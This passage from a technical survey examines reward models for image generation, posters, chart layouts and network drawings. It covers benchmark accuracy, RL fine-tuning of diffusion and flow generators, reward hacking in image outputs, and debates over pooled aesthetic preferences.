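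Judges that write out their reasons have done better in other tests. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge of this kind that beat every open single-score model on three benchmarks. But it also differed from those models in training data and starting network, so the written reasons may not explain the whole gain.

*PosterReward* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison by testing a reward model for posters with and without a written analysis. In the full version, one network describes the poster's strengths and faults, and a second network computes the score from this description and the image. Adding the analysis raised accuracy from 83.9% to 85.7% on one set of posters and from 85.0% to 85.8% on another. Further training the network that writes the analysis raised accuracy to 86.7% and 86.0%. The gain is consistent but small for a system that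 needs two large networks.

Image judges may get much of the benefit of written reasoning without producing any when they score an image. Hoi (2026), in *Z-Reward*, trained a 27-billion-parameter judge to reason in writing, then trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce its scores without the reasoning. The large model matched human preferences 89.6% of the time and the small one 88.6%. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) also uses written analysis only during training, because generating it for every image takes too much computation.

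### One overall score or several

A beautiful image may be missing the cat that the prompt asked for, or the cat may be there but have five legs. Both faults lower an overall score, so the score alone doesn't show which one occurred. Separate scores for prompt match and for visual errors would show this, if people can give them reliably.

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), three people scored each image from 1 to 5 on qualities such as plausibility and match to the prompt. All three gave the same score on about 25% of images, and their scores were within one point of each other on about 85%. Most scores fell near the middle of the scale, so many would have been within a point of each other by chance.

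Prompt match is easier to break into questions with definite answers. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each prompt into a checklist. For "a red bicycle leaning against a blue door", the checklist might include "Is there a bicycle?", "Is the bicycle red?" and "Is there a door?" A vision-language model answers each question, and the score is the share of yes answers. If there is no bicycle, the software automatically marks "Is the bicycle red?" as no, so that a red object elsewhere can't earn credit. The model chosen as judge agreed with a human annotator on 91.9% of 1,810 such questions.

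Ban and colleagues compared 11 generators' checklist scores on 310 difficult prompts with their places on Arena's leaderboard. Recraft V4 came fourth on the checklist but 29th on the leaderboard, while Hunyuan Image 3.0 came tenth on the checklist and 15th on the leaderboard. They conclude that the leaderboard's votes are a weak guide to how well an image matches its prompt.

That claim may be too strong. Of the 11 generators, the same three ranked highest on both measures, and the same one came last. The checklist prompts also averaged about 430 words, while the leaderboard covers many simpler requests, where most generators may include everything the user asked for. But the order in the middle of the ranking differs enough between the two measures that a designer who needs every detail would want a separate score.

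### When separate scores did not help

If people's overall choices depend on several qualities, a reward model might learn better from scores for each quality. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this on about 5,000 images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for use as a phone background, on a T-shirt or in a presentation, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one overall score.

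One reward model was trained directly on the overall scores. Another predicted up to 12 attributes, such as distortion, brightness and whether the objects matched the prompt, then combined them in a weighted sum. AI models supplied the attribute labels. The direct model predicted people's ratings better and didn't require collecting these extra labels.

The difference didn't carry over to choosing images. When each model selected its highest-rated images from newly generated ones, people preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's 24.9%, and were unsure in the remaining half of cases. They were unsure even more often about most single qualities, including "chaotic" (73.9%) and "funny" (98.6%). They were unsure least often about distortion (31.3%).

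An overall judgment took 53 seconds on average, while answering all eight questions about image quality would take about 186. Judging distortion alone took 56 seconds.

A second experiment replaced people's ratings with an artificial rule that labeled an image good or bad according to whether it was photorealistic, compelling and chaotic. A model that learned those three attributes now beat the direct model. Adding other attributes to the three made little difference, and using only irrelevant ones made the predictions much worse. Separate scores can therefore help when the designer knows which qualities matter, but nobody knew which ones mattered to real people.

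These results don't rule out that attribute scores from people could help, because the labels came from AI models and may not have matched what people see. Collins and colleagues also point to the simple weighted sum and the fixed image features as possible causes of the weak results. Separate judgments worked much better for the robot arms that Torne and colleagues trained, but those judgments came from people, and the robots received each score separately instead of one combined number. In the image study, the attributes were useful only if they improved the prediction of an overall rating, which people can give directly.

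### Posters with text and layout

A poster needs an attractive picture, readable and correctly spelled text, and a sensible layout. General image reward models are trained on few examples of design, since it makes up only 9.9% of HPSv3's dataset. Lai and colleagues tested several of these models on two sets of posters. The basic set came from three older generators whose results vary widely in quality, and the advanced set came from stronger generators, so its posters differed less in quality. Four professional annotators reviewed the pairs of posters.

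| Model | Input | Basic posters | Advanced posters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | One poster | 60.7% | 49.3% |
| PickScore | One poster | 66.7% | 44.1% |
| HPSv2 | One poster | 70.8% | 43.7% |
| HPSv3 | One poster | 72.9% | 41.2% |
| PosterReward | One poster | 86.7% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Two posters | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two posters | 79.3% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | Two posters | 85.4% | 82.9% |

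On the advanced posters, all four general reward models picked the better design less than half the time. HPSv3 was the best of the four on basic posters but the worst on these. Random guessing would average 50%, so HPSv3 probably favours some visual quality that the weaker design often had. For example, it might score a richly detailed picture highly even when the text over it is unreadable.

The general vision-language models did better, and GPT-5 came close to the specialised model without any training on poster preferences. The failure is therefore specific to reward models fitted to ordinary pictures. Some vision-language models, however, tended to favour whichever poster came first. As a result, Qwen3-VL-Plus was right on 98.7% of advanced pairs when the correct answer was yes and on 14.2% when it was no.

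PosterReward learned from about 70,000 comparisons made by AI models rather than people. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5V judged each candidate pair in both orders, and the team kept the pairs on which the models gave a reliable answer. PosterReward therefore learned partly to reproduce GPT-5's judgment, but it is cheaper to run and can score one poster at a time.

The advanced test used the same generators as the training data, which may have helped PosterReward. Its 86.7% on the basic set is better evidence, because those posters came from generators absent from its training. But Lai and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least three of the four annotators agreed, so neither test includes pairs that split the annotators evenly.

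## Training image generators on predicted preference

Engineers can use a reward model's scores to train an image generator, as well as to choose among finished pictures. Automatic scores usually rise after this training, but there is less evidence that people prefer the resulting images.

### How generators turn noise into pictures

A diffusion model learns to predict the original training images from copies with random noise added. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens of steps, guided by the prompt. Flow models, which many recent generators use, work similarly. They learn the direction, called the velocity, that leads from an image to pure noise, and follow it backwards to make a new image. A standard flow model adds no randomness after the starting noise, so the same noise and prompt always give the same image.

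### Four ways to use the score

The simplest method is to generate several images and keep the one with the highest score, as in the PickScore test. This can work well, but it requires generating many images for each one the user sees. Engineers can also train the generator on those of its own images that score above some threshold, then repeat the process.

The next method passes the reward's gradient back through the generator. Both the generator and the reward model are usually neural networks, so engineers can calculate how a small change in each of the generator's weights would change the picture and therefore its score. They then move all the weights in the direction that raises the score. The ImageReward team introduced one such method, ReFL, and DRaFT is a later one. These methods can't use a reward without a gradient, such as a program that counts objects. Hong, Kao and colleagues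 (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, describe earlier evidence that DRaFT sometimes reduced variety and produced visual patterns specific to the reward. They also cite a hypothesis that direct access to the gradient makes a reward easier to exploit.

Reinforcement learning needs only the score. Its difficulty is that nobody can easily compute how likely a diffusion model is to produce a particular finished picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by treating each denoising step as an action. At every step, the model draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution around its own prediction, and the probability of that one draw is easy to compute. The method, DDPO, changes the generator's weights in the direction

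score of the finished image × sum over steps of the gradient of log p(next image | current image, prompt)

which makes every step that led to a high-scoring picture more likely.

DDPO raised rewards for small files, large files and predicted beauty more efficiently than repeated training on the generator's best images. As a side effect, the beauty reward turned realistic animals into artistic drawings. Rewarding matches to prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" also made nearly all the pictures more cartoon-like, although cartoon style wasn't part of the reward. DPOK, which another team developed at the same time, added a penalty for departing from the original model. According to Black and colleagues, DPOK mostly trained a separate model for each prompt.

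Flow models need an extra change, because reinforcement learning has to try different actions and a flow model always takes the same path. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, add noise at every step and correct the velocity so that the overall spread of images stays the same. The generator then makes a group of images for each prompt, and each image's score counts relative to its group:

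advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If four images score 20, 21, 22 and 25, their average is 22 and their standard deviation is 1.87. The advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60, so training makes the last image's steps more likely and the first two images' steps less likely. Flow-GRPO uses 10 denoising steps during training instead of 40, which made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward.

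Diffusion-DPO, from 2023, adapts DPO, which trains on preferences without a separate reward model, to pairs of images where a person chose one over the other. Because the probability of a whole image is hard to compute, the method uses denoising error instead. It adds noise to both images and trains the generator to improve at denoising the chosen image more than the rejected one, relative to the original model, which again serves as an anchor.

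### The penalty for departing from the original

For reinforcement learning, the objective is the same as for text, except that the penalty applies at every denoising step:

average score − τ × sum over steps of KL(new model's step, original model's step)

In Flow-GRPO, the KL penalty at each step is proportional to the squared distance between the velocities of the trained model and the reference model, so it is small when both models would change the picture in nearly the same way.

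Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of three rewards, with and without the penalty. The first reward checks the number, colour and position of objects, the second checks the spelling of text in the image, and the third is PickScore. The table shows the result on the trained task and two automatic scores on a separate set of prompts. DeQA measures image quality.

| Training reward | KL penalty | Result on trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
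|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | Objects 63%, text 59%, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Object checks | No | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Object checks | Yes | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text checks | No | 93% | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text checks | Yes | 92% | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

With the object and text checks, the penalty preserved image quality and barely reduced performance on the trained task, although training took longer. With PickScore, image quality seemed fine without the penalty, but the pictures all converged on one style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results. The table doesn't show this collapse because none of its scores measures variety.

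The model may also have learned a narrower skill from the object checks than its 95% score would indicate. Flow-GRPO did better than the original model on a second benchmark with different objects and relations, especially on spatial positions. But in *Getting Space Right*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on benchmark checks kept improving on that benchmark while getting worse on other prompts, where they eventually did worse than the original model. They attribute this to rigid checks that fail when one object hides another, and to training on prompts for complex scenes before the model has learned simpler skills. Their own reward model breaks a prompt into separate claims and uses tools such as a depth estimator to check the uncertain ones.

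### Whether people prefer the results

A "win rate" in this field may come from scoring models instead of human judges. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports win rates against the generator SDXL based on scores from PickScore, HPSv2, CLIP, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. If a generator trained on PickScore wins according to PickScore, the result mainly shows that the training succeeded in optimising PickScore.

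Human tests of Diffusion-DPO have been small. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the paper on Stable Diffusion 3, applied the method to versions of that model with 2 and 8 billion parameters. About three people voted on each comparison for 128 prompts, and they favoured the versions trained with Diffusion-DPO. Sample pictures from those versions were generally more attractive than the originals, with better spelling. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compared a newer method with Diffusion-DPO and other baselines on 500 image pairs, each judged by two or three annotators. This kind of test can rank training methods, but it doesn't measure how much Diffusion-DPO improved the original model.

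The Arena study of October 2026 has stronger human evidence. Ban and colleagues trained two generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, and entered them on Arena's public leaderboard, where voting is blind. Arena scores are Elo ratings, so a gap between two scores implies a win rate:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

| Generator | Score before | Score after | Implied win rate of the trained version |
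|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 1,133 ± 14 | 1,202 ± 13 | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 | 1,204 ± 4 | 1,224 ± 13 | 53% |

The FLUX gain is well outside the margins of error. The Ideogram gain is small, about 20 points, and the original version already led the leaderboard's open models. Voters compared the original and trained versions with many other generators rather than with each other, so the 60% and 53% figures depend on the rating formula. Ban and colleagues don't report the number of votes.

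Ban and colleagues also had two AI models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, compare the trained generators directly with the originals. For the final FLUX recipe, the win rate from the AI judges ranged from 57% to 66%, depending on the judge and the reward model. The 60% win rate implied by the human votes falls within that range, which gives some reason to trust the AI judges on the many variants that people never voted on.

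### What each reward contributed

The Arena recipe combines three rewards. The preference reward comes from the model trained on Arena's votes. The faithfulness reward is the share of a prompt's checklist questions, 18 on average, that the picture satisfies. The constraint reward uses a similar checklist of things the user didn't want.

Extra details aren't always a fault, so an AI model first classifies each prompt as strict, neutral or open. For example, "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. The constraint reward applies only to strict prompts, which make up about a third of the 10,000 training prompts. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the AI model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

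Before adding the three rewards, the software subtracts each one's average and divides by its standard deviation so that all three have equal weight. Otherwise, the reward with the widest range of scores would dominate the total.

The next table gives the AI judges' win rates for FLUX.2 against the original model. No people took part in these comparisons.

| Reward during training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
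|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Faithfulness only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference and faithfulness | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| With constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| With constraints on strict prompts only | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| With vetoes for known faults as well | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Training a generator only on a preference score learned from five million votes made it no better than the original according to one judge and worse according to the other. As training went on, the score kept rising while the pictures left out more of what was in the prompt. Attractive pictures could score well despite the omissions. Training only on faithfulness to the prompt gave even worse results, because the pictures lost detail and sometimes the requested style.

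Combining the two accounts for most of the gain, but it also led the generator to start adding objects that made the checklist easier to satisfy. When one prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator put a solid toy horse on the table. The constraint reward discouraged such additions, but when it was applied to every prompt, it also removed backgrounds that suited the picture.

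The differences between the lower rows are less certain. Each figure has a margin of about 2.5 points and comes from one training run, from which the team chose the best of five saved versions using the same prompts. On 791 prompts from another source, the strict-only constraint added less than one point to preference and faithfulness, although applying constraints to every prompt was still clearly harmful. Human votes can't settle the matter because the model in the fifth row scored 1,190 on the leaderboard and the final one 1,202, a difference within the margin of error.

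For Ideogram 4, training on predicted preference alone worked much worse, with a 27% win rate as judged by Gemini. Training also damaged the model's ability to write text, one of its strengths, so the team added a separate reward for correct spelling to every run.

### Faults that needed a veto

Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures of their best FLUX model from the first stage and found two recurring faults. The model often added garbled text that nobody had requested, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also tended to make images look like photographs, so a request for a storybook illustration in the style of Elsa Beskow produced a realistic image.

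Each fault has its own detector. A vision-language model can spot garbled text in a single image. Excessive realism is harder to judge from one image, so the detector compares the new picture with the original model's picture for the same prompt to determine which is more photorealistic. This comparison is skipped when the user wanted a photograph.

When a detector finds a fault, it cancels any positive preference reward. An image whose predicted preference is two standard deviations above average would normally earn 2, but it earns 0 if it contains garbled text. A faulty image that scores −1 stays at −1. An image without the fault earns no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by passing the detector's check. When the team instead added the detectors' outputs to the total as another reward, the Gemini win rate was 52.6%, compared with 63.5% when faults cancelled positive preference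 rewards.

The model trained with the veto had no higher an overall win rate than the model trained without it, but it won more often for faithfulness and clean text and less often for composition. The two models also often failed on different prompts. One clearly lost on 204 and the other on 234, with only 92 in common, which is probably why averaging their weights helped. Averaging two saved versions from the same run gave a lower win rate, 64.4%.

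### Reward hacking with one reward or several

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds an image piece by piece instead of denoising it, to study how different rewards go wrong. They used HPS, which predicts human preference, and two rewards that score how well the image matches the prompt. One uses Grounding DINO, a network that finds named objects in a picture, and the other is a fine-tuned vision-language model.

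Each reward mostly improved the qualities it measured at the expense of the others. Training on HPS produced bright, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. Training on the prompt-match rewards produced simple scenes with easily recognisable objects, and scores for beauty and human preference fell.

Combining HPS with the object detector improved both kinds of score more steadily, but the colours remained unrealistic. Every version also produced structural faults, called artefacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

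Averaging several rewards can't correct for a fault that none of them detects. For a prompt asking for a wooden table and a fabric hat, the researchers compared a clean picture with one that had artefacts. The object detector and the other prompt-match reward both scored each picture 1.0, while HPS scored the clean one 0.2878 and the faulty one 0.2893. Any weighted average of the three therefore favours the faulty picture slightly, or at best treats the two as equal. Across 202 such pairs, HPS scored the clean image higher 53% of the time, compared with 68% for ImageReward.

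Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, needed only about 200 labelled images. Its score is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" rather than "yes" when asked whether an image contains artefacts. Software repeatedly rewrote the question so that the scores would separate clean images from faulty ones more reliably. With the final version, the clean image scored higher 80% of the time.

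The table shows the results of adding this reward to the training of the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. GPT-4o, another AI model, did the scoring.

| Training reward | Match to prompt | Realism | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Object detector | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Object detector and ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
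| HPS and object detector | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| All three | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

Training on HPS alone made the pictures prettier but less realistic than the original model's. If realism is part of the goal, this fits the practical definition of reward hacking, under which the trained model does worse than its starting point. Averaging HPS with the object detector's score avoided that loss. Adding the artefact detector made the pictures more realistic still, but usually less pretty.

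These scores come from an AI model, so we don't know whether people would accept that trade. In the smaller 1-billion-parameter version, even the generator trained on HPS alone scored higher than the original on all three measures. The evidence of reward hacking for that version comes from other automatic scores and from looking at the pictures. An artefact detector, like the vetoes in the Arena study, protects only against the faults it was trained to recognise.

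### When the user wants an ugly picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, which applies even if a reward model predicts average taste perfectly. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, they argue that training on one pooled score overrides people's requests for something unconventional. They first published the paper in December 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

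Pooling people's preferences into one reward model can leave a minority with almost none of the pictures it prefers. Suppose 70% of people prefer glossy pictures, 30% prefer muted ones, and the generator starts out producing equal numbers of each. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between the two styles is log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Training with a penalty weight τ of 1 gives 70% glossy pictures, matching the split in taste. A τ of 0.1 gives about 4,800 glossy pictures for every muted one. The reward model describes the population correctly in both cases, but the weaker penalty gives nearly everyone the majority's choice.

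Guo and colleagues tested what happens when a user explicitly asks for the minority style. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions, adding to each two to four qualities that people usually mark down, such as darkness, clashing colours or gloom. Each generator made one picture from the ordinary caption and another from the rewritten one. Reward models were then given the rewritten caption and had to choose the picture that fitted it better. A large vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and it agreed strongly with human judgments (Cohen's kappa of 0.80).

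| Model | Chose the picture that fitted the request |
|---|---|
| BLIP, not trained on preferences | 96.5% |
| CLIP, not trained on preferences | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP could match the pictures to the prompts, so the prompts weren't too complicated for models of this kind. The preference-trained models did worse, some much more so than others. HPSv3 was the most accurate of them on its own test of ordinary preferences, but here it chose the wrong picture more than half the time.

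The problem extends to emotion. In a test reported on Guo and colleagues' conference poster, when the prompt asked for an angry face, HPSv3 picked the angry version 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

Generators trained on such scores showed the same tendency. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made for the unconventional request fitted that request no better than the picture it made for the ordinary caption. The tendency was milder in the Flow-GRPO model trained on PickScore, which made more conventionally attractive pictures than the original model but didn't fail to meet significantly more requests.

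The paper's best-known result is that HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical attractive AI-generated images score between 10 and 15. This is weak evidence, because a Bradley-Terry model learns from differences between images that share a prompt, so its scores for unrelated pictures are less comparable than they seem. The model's training data also included few paintings. Guo and colleagues accept that real art differs from the training data, but argue that a generator will learn to avoid any style that earns low rewards, whatever the reason for the low scores. The 300 requests support their case better, because in those cases the reward model was told what the user wanted.

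### The average as a default

One reply is that a company has to choose some default, and pleasing most people is a fair way to choose it. Someone who types "a lighthouse" probably doesn't want a blurred, gloomy image. Critics could also say that many of the benchmark's qualities are technical flaws rather than artistic choices.

Guo and colleagues answer that, of the qualities they tested, only lack of clarity could count as a technical flaw, and that photographers use blur deliberately. They also say that a majority's comfort doesn't justify ignoring a minority. But they accept that a system may follow general taste by default if it changes course when a user asks for something else, so the disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests. A system can reasonably rely on a population average when the prompt leaves the style open, but shouldn't use it to override a style the user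 has specified.

The Arena study found the same fault. Although its researchers wanted to win more votes, they had to stop the generator from turning requested illustrations into photographs. Their strict, neutral and open labels partly solve the problem by making the generator's freedom depend on the prompt.

Guo and colleagues want users to have a setting that adjusts the strength of the aesthetic training or turns it off. This is technically plausible because many teams, including Ban and colleagues, store the results of preference training in a small set of add-on weights and leave the original model unchanged, so a service could offer both versions. Google's Nano Banana also did well on both ordinary and unconventional requests, which suggests that doing well on one kind doesn't require doing worse on the other. Nobody has shown how often users would change such a setting, or whether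 they would like the results. Guo and colleagues also recommend more varied annotators and openness about what the reward favours.

Some critics doubt that fitting people's current preferences is the right goal for art. *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, a 2024 philosophy paper by Helliwell, argues that people shouldn't want AI to match human aesthetic values completely. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, gives the example of a reward model trained on Parisian taste in the 1860s. It would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below conventional academic paintings, which would have matched its raters' taste but not the painting's later reputation. Letting users choose a style would only partly help, because someone would first have to think of asking for a style that almost nobody likes yet.

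## Chart layouts and network drawings scored from many people's choices

Charting software also has to choose a default look for everyone. When someone adds bars to a chart, Microsoft Excel keeps the chart the same size and makes the bars thinner, even if a wider chart would look better. Software could use a learned score to pick a better layout for each chart.

### Bar charts and 416 crowd workers

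In *Learning to Automate Chart Layout Configurations Using Crowdsourced Paired Comparison*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021) built LQ2 (Layout Quality Quantifier), a reward model for bar charts. Their first experiment varied the number of bars, the shape of the chart and the bandwidth, which is the share of each bar's slot that the bar fills. The sampled values allowed 1,575 combinations. The second experiment added the chart's orientation and the length and angle of its labels, which allowed 87,360 combinations.

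The raters were 416 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each pair of charts showed the same data in two layouts. Three workers judged each pair by choosing the better-looking layout, and they could not declare a tie. One pair in each batch appeared twice with the charts swapped, and the team discarded the batch if the worker's two answers differed.

All three workers agreed on 45.6% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. In the remaining pairs, two workers outvoted the third. On average, then, two workers agreed about 64% of the time, close to the 65.3% for ImageReward's annotators.

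The team trained and tested LQ2 only on the unanimous pairs, 1,177 in the first experiment and 1,333 in the second, so its accuracy wasn't measured on pairs that people disagreed about. A unanimous vote also doesn't guarantee a clear preference, because three people guessing will agree a quarter of the time. If workers had guessed on every pair without an obvious winner, about 40% of the unanimous pairs would be unanimous by chance.

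Software, rather than raters, decided some pairs in the second experiment. It marked a chart as the loser if the chart had overlapping labels, or was horizontal with rotated labels. The model could then learn these rules along with people's choices, but its accuracy in that experiment partly measures how well it learned the rules. Wu and colleagues don't report how many pairs the rules decided.

After the first round of training, the team collected more comparisons in two ways. One favoured settings that had often won, and the other sampled more finely where the learned score was nearly flat, since the peak might lie there. Before this step, the model could reject bad layouts but gave most others similarly high scores. Afterwards, it gave the highest scores to a small range of settings.

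### Settings instead of pixels

LQ2 is a small neural network that scores a chart from its settings rather than its image. The team also tried networks that use images, but they took a long time to train and didn't perform particularly well. Using settings makes scoring fast, but LQ2 can't take into account colour or the shape of the data.

The network trains with a margin loss instead of the usual logistic one:

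loss = max(0, m − (score of chosen − score of rejected))

In the first experiment, the margin m was 0.12. If the chosen chart scores 0.05 higher than the other, the loss is 0.07, and if it scores at least 0.12 higher, the loss is zero. This loss ranks charts but, unlike the Bradley-Terry model, doesn't convert a score difference into a probability.

The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, averaged over ten random splits of the data. The hand-made metrics come from graphic design and measure qualities such as white space and balance.

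| Method | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| LQ2 | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| Linear model of the same settings | 70.8% | 64.5% |
| Four hand-made metrics, with learned weights | 60.8% | 68.7% |
| Best single hand-made metric | 57.3% | 63.2% |

The linear model gives each setting one fixed weight, which works less well when the settings depend on each other. Horizontal labels look fine on a chart with five bars but overlap on one with thirty, so no single weight for label angle suits both charts.

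The choices also contained cycles, such as chart A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The first experiment had 21 cycles of three charts, 23 of four, 10 of five and 32 of six. No set of scores can match every choice in a cycle. If each winner must outscore the loser by a margin of 0.12, chart A in a three-chart cycle would have to outscore itself by 0.36. Wu and colleagues suggest that cycles may be why the model's scores covered a narrower range in the first experiment than in the second. A cycle doesn't prove that any one person had circular preferences, because different workers judged different pairs and some of their agreement was due to chance.

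The trained model scores charts higher when vertical bars fill about 80% of their slots and when labels that have to be rotated are set at 45 degrees rather than 90. Wu and colleagues present these patterns as hypotheses for controlled experiments, not as design rules.

### Better than amateurs, then level with them

To test whether people prefer the optimised charts, the team had software try every available combination of settings and keep the one that LQ2 scored highest. Other crowd workers adjusted the same charts by hand until they were satisfied. Ten new raters then compared each pair of results and had to choose one, across 50 design problems in the first study and 80 in the second.

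| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Possible designs | 1,575 | 87,360 |
| Settings to adjust | 2 | 4 |
| Average time spent by hand | 49.7 s | 70.4 s |
| Average number of manual changes | 8.9 | 17.2 |
| LQ2 against manual layouts | LQ2 preferred | No significant difference |
| LQ2 against software defaults | LQ2 preferred | LQ2 preferred |

The defaults came from Excel in the first study and from Vega-Lite, a charting library, in the second. LQ2 beat the layouts people made by hand in the first study, but this is less impressive than it sounds because those layouts weren't significantly better than Excel's defaults. The workers were also amateurs, so neither study shows how LQ2 compares with a professional designer.

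In the second study, people made more changes and got better results, while LQ2 had to cover a space 55 times as large with only slightly more training pairs. Even so, matching a minute of someone's work without any effort from the user is useful. The evaluation was also more thorough than most image reward models get, because people compared the optimised charts with realistic alternatives.

### One drawing out of eight

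A network drawing shows people, web pages or power stations as dots, with lines for the links between them. The data don't include positions for the dots, so an algorithm sets them, often by minimising some quantity. One common choice, stress, measures how far the distances on the page depart from the number of links separating each pair of dots. Another is the number of crossing lines. Neither reliably predicts which drawing people prefer. In earlier experiments, people chose the drawing with less stress 57% of the time and the one with fewer crossings 65% of the time.

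For *Beauty in the Eye of AI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) drew each of 11,531 networks, which averaged 52 dots, with eight popular algorithms. Participants saw the eight drawings of a network in random order and clicked the one they liked most. The instructions didn't mention line crossings or symmetry, but in a later survey participants often gave both as reasons for their choices.

The study recruited 27 people, 23 of them complete novices, and excluded two who rarely agreed with the others. The remaining 25 made 64,222 choices, three to seven per network. The labelling took 172 person-hours, spread over more than three years.

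Two people chose the same drawing 38.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random picks. All the raters agreed on only 5% of the networks. Part of the disagreement is superficial, because some algorithms produce nearly identical drawings. Counting such drawings as the same raised agreement to 50%.

### Training on the full spread of votes

Zhang and colleagues trained vision models to predict which of the eight drawings a person would choose. One network turns each drawing into a list of numbers, and a second network takes all eight lists and outputs the probability that each drawing is chosen. For the first network, they tried ResNet-50, an older image classifier, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without human labels.

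At first, the team trained only on networks where everyone had agreed. This gave clean labels but left just 519 examples. The alternative was to use every vote. If three of five raters choose drawing A and two choose B, the model's target is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. The loss is

loss = −(q₁ log p₁ + q₂ log p₂ + … + q₈ log p₈)

where each q is a drawing's share of the votes and each p is the model's predicted probability. In this example, predicting 0.6 and 0.4 gives a loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. A model that gives A 98% and B 1% has a loss of 1.85, even though A was the favourite. The model therefore learns to be unsure where people are divided.

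The table shows how often each fine-tuned model matched a person's choice on 1,000 test networks.

| Training data | ResNet | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 519 unanimous networks | 17.4% | 33.1% |
| The same networks, each shown in ten different orders | 18.4% | 33.4% |
| 10,000 networks with all their votes | 35.0% | 36.8% |

ResNet's accuracy doubled, while DINOv2 gained less because it was already much better with few examples. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the divided votes, since the last row also has 19 times as many networks. Training on the majority's favourite across all 10,000 would have helped separate the two effects, but the team rejected that option because it discards votes and leaves ties unresolved. The result does at least show that discarding every disagreement lowers accuracy. LQ2's team discarded more than half of its pairs this way.

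### A popular algorithm as the baseline

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DINOv2, at 36.8%, performs close to an average human labeller, at 38.3%. But a much simpler program that always picked the Kamada-Kawai algorithm's drawing would match people more often than either, because that algorithm produced 42.5% of the drawings people chose in the test set.

Judging by the paper's counts, the model also seems to have learned little beyond which algorithms are popular. It chose Kamada-Kawai for 49.5% of the networks and another algorithm, Neato, for 43.6%, while people chose Neato 34.8% of the time. The model matched 36.8% of people's choices. Picking algorithms at random in the model's own proportions, regardless of the network, would have matched 36.7%.

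The model still had to recognise the favoured styles from unlabelled pictures, which is an achievement. But there is little sign that it can identify when a particular network would look better in another style. It picked the favourite for only 28.9% of the 45 test networks where everyone agreed on one, although that sample is small.

The team also tested language models. GPT-4o mini, from 2024, matched people's choices 19.7% of the time when given the pictures, and 33.1% when given DINOv2's numbers for each drawing instead, along with one example of a person's choice. With the second kind of input, GPT-5 scored 27.8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 14.8%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.7% and Qwen3 scored 11.8%. The last two scores are no better than guessing. Those four models date from 2025, so none of the five is current, and long lists of numbers are an unusual way to present a drawing.

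So far, this work predicts choices among finished drawings and doesn't generate new layouts. An earlier system, SmartGD, learns to draw networks from examples of good drawings, but its examples came from a program that applied a formula. Zhang and colleagues want to use their models to label many more drawings and then train a system like SmartGD on the results. Nobody has yet tested whether people would prefer that system's drawings. If the labels mostly favour Kamada-Kawai, the new system might only learn to imitate that existing algorithm.

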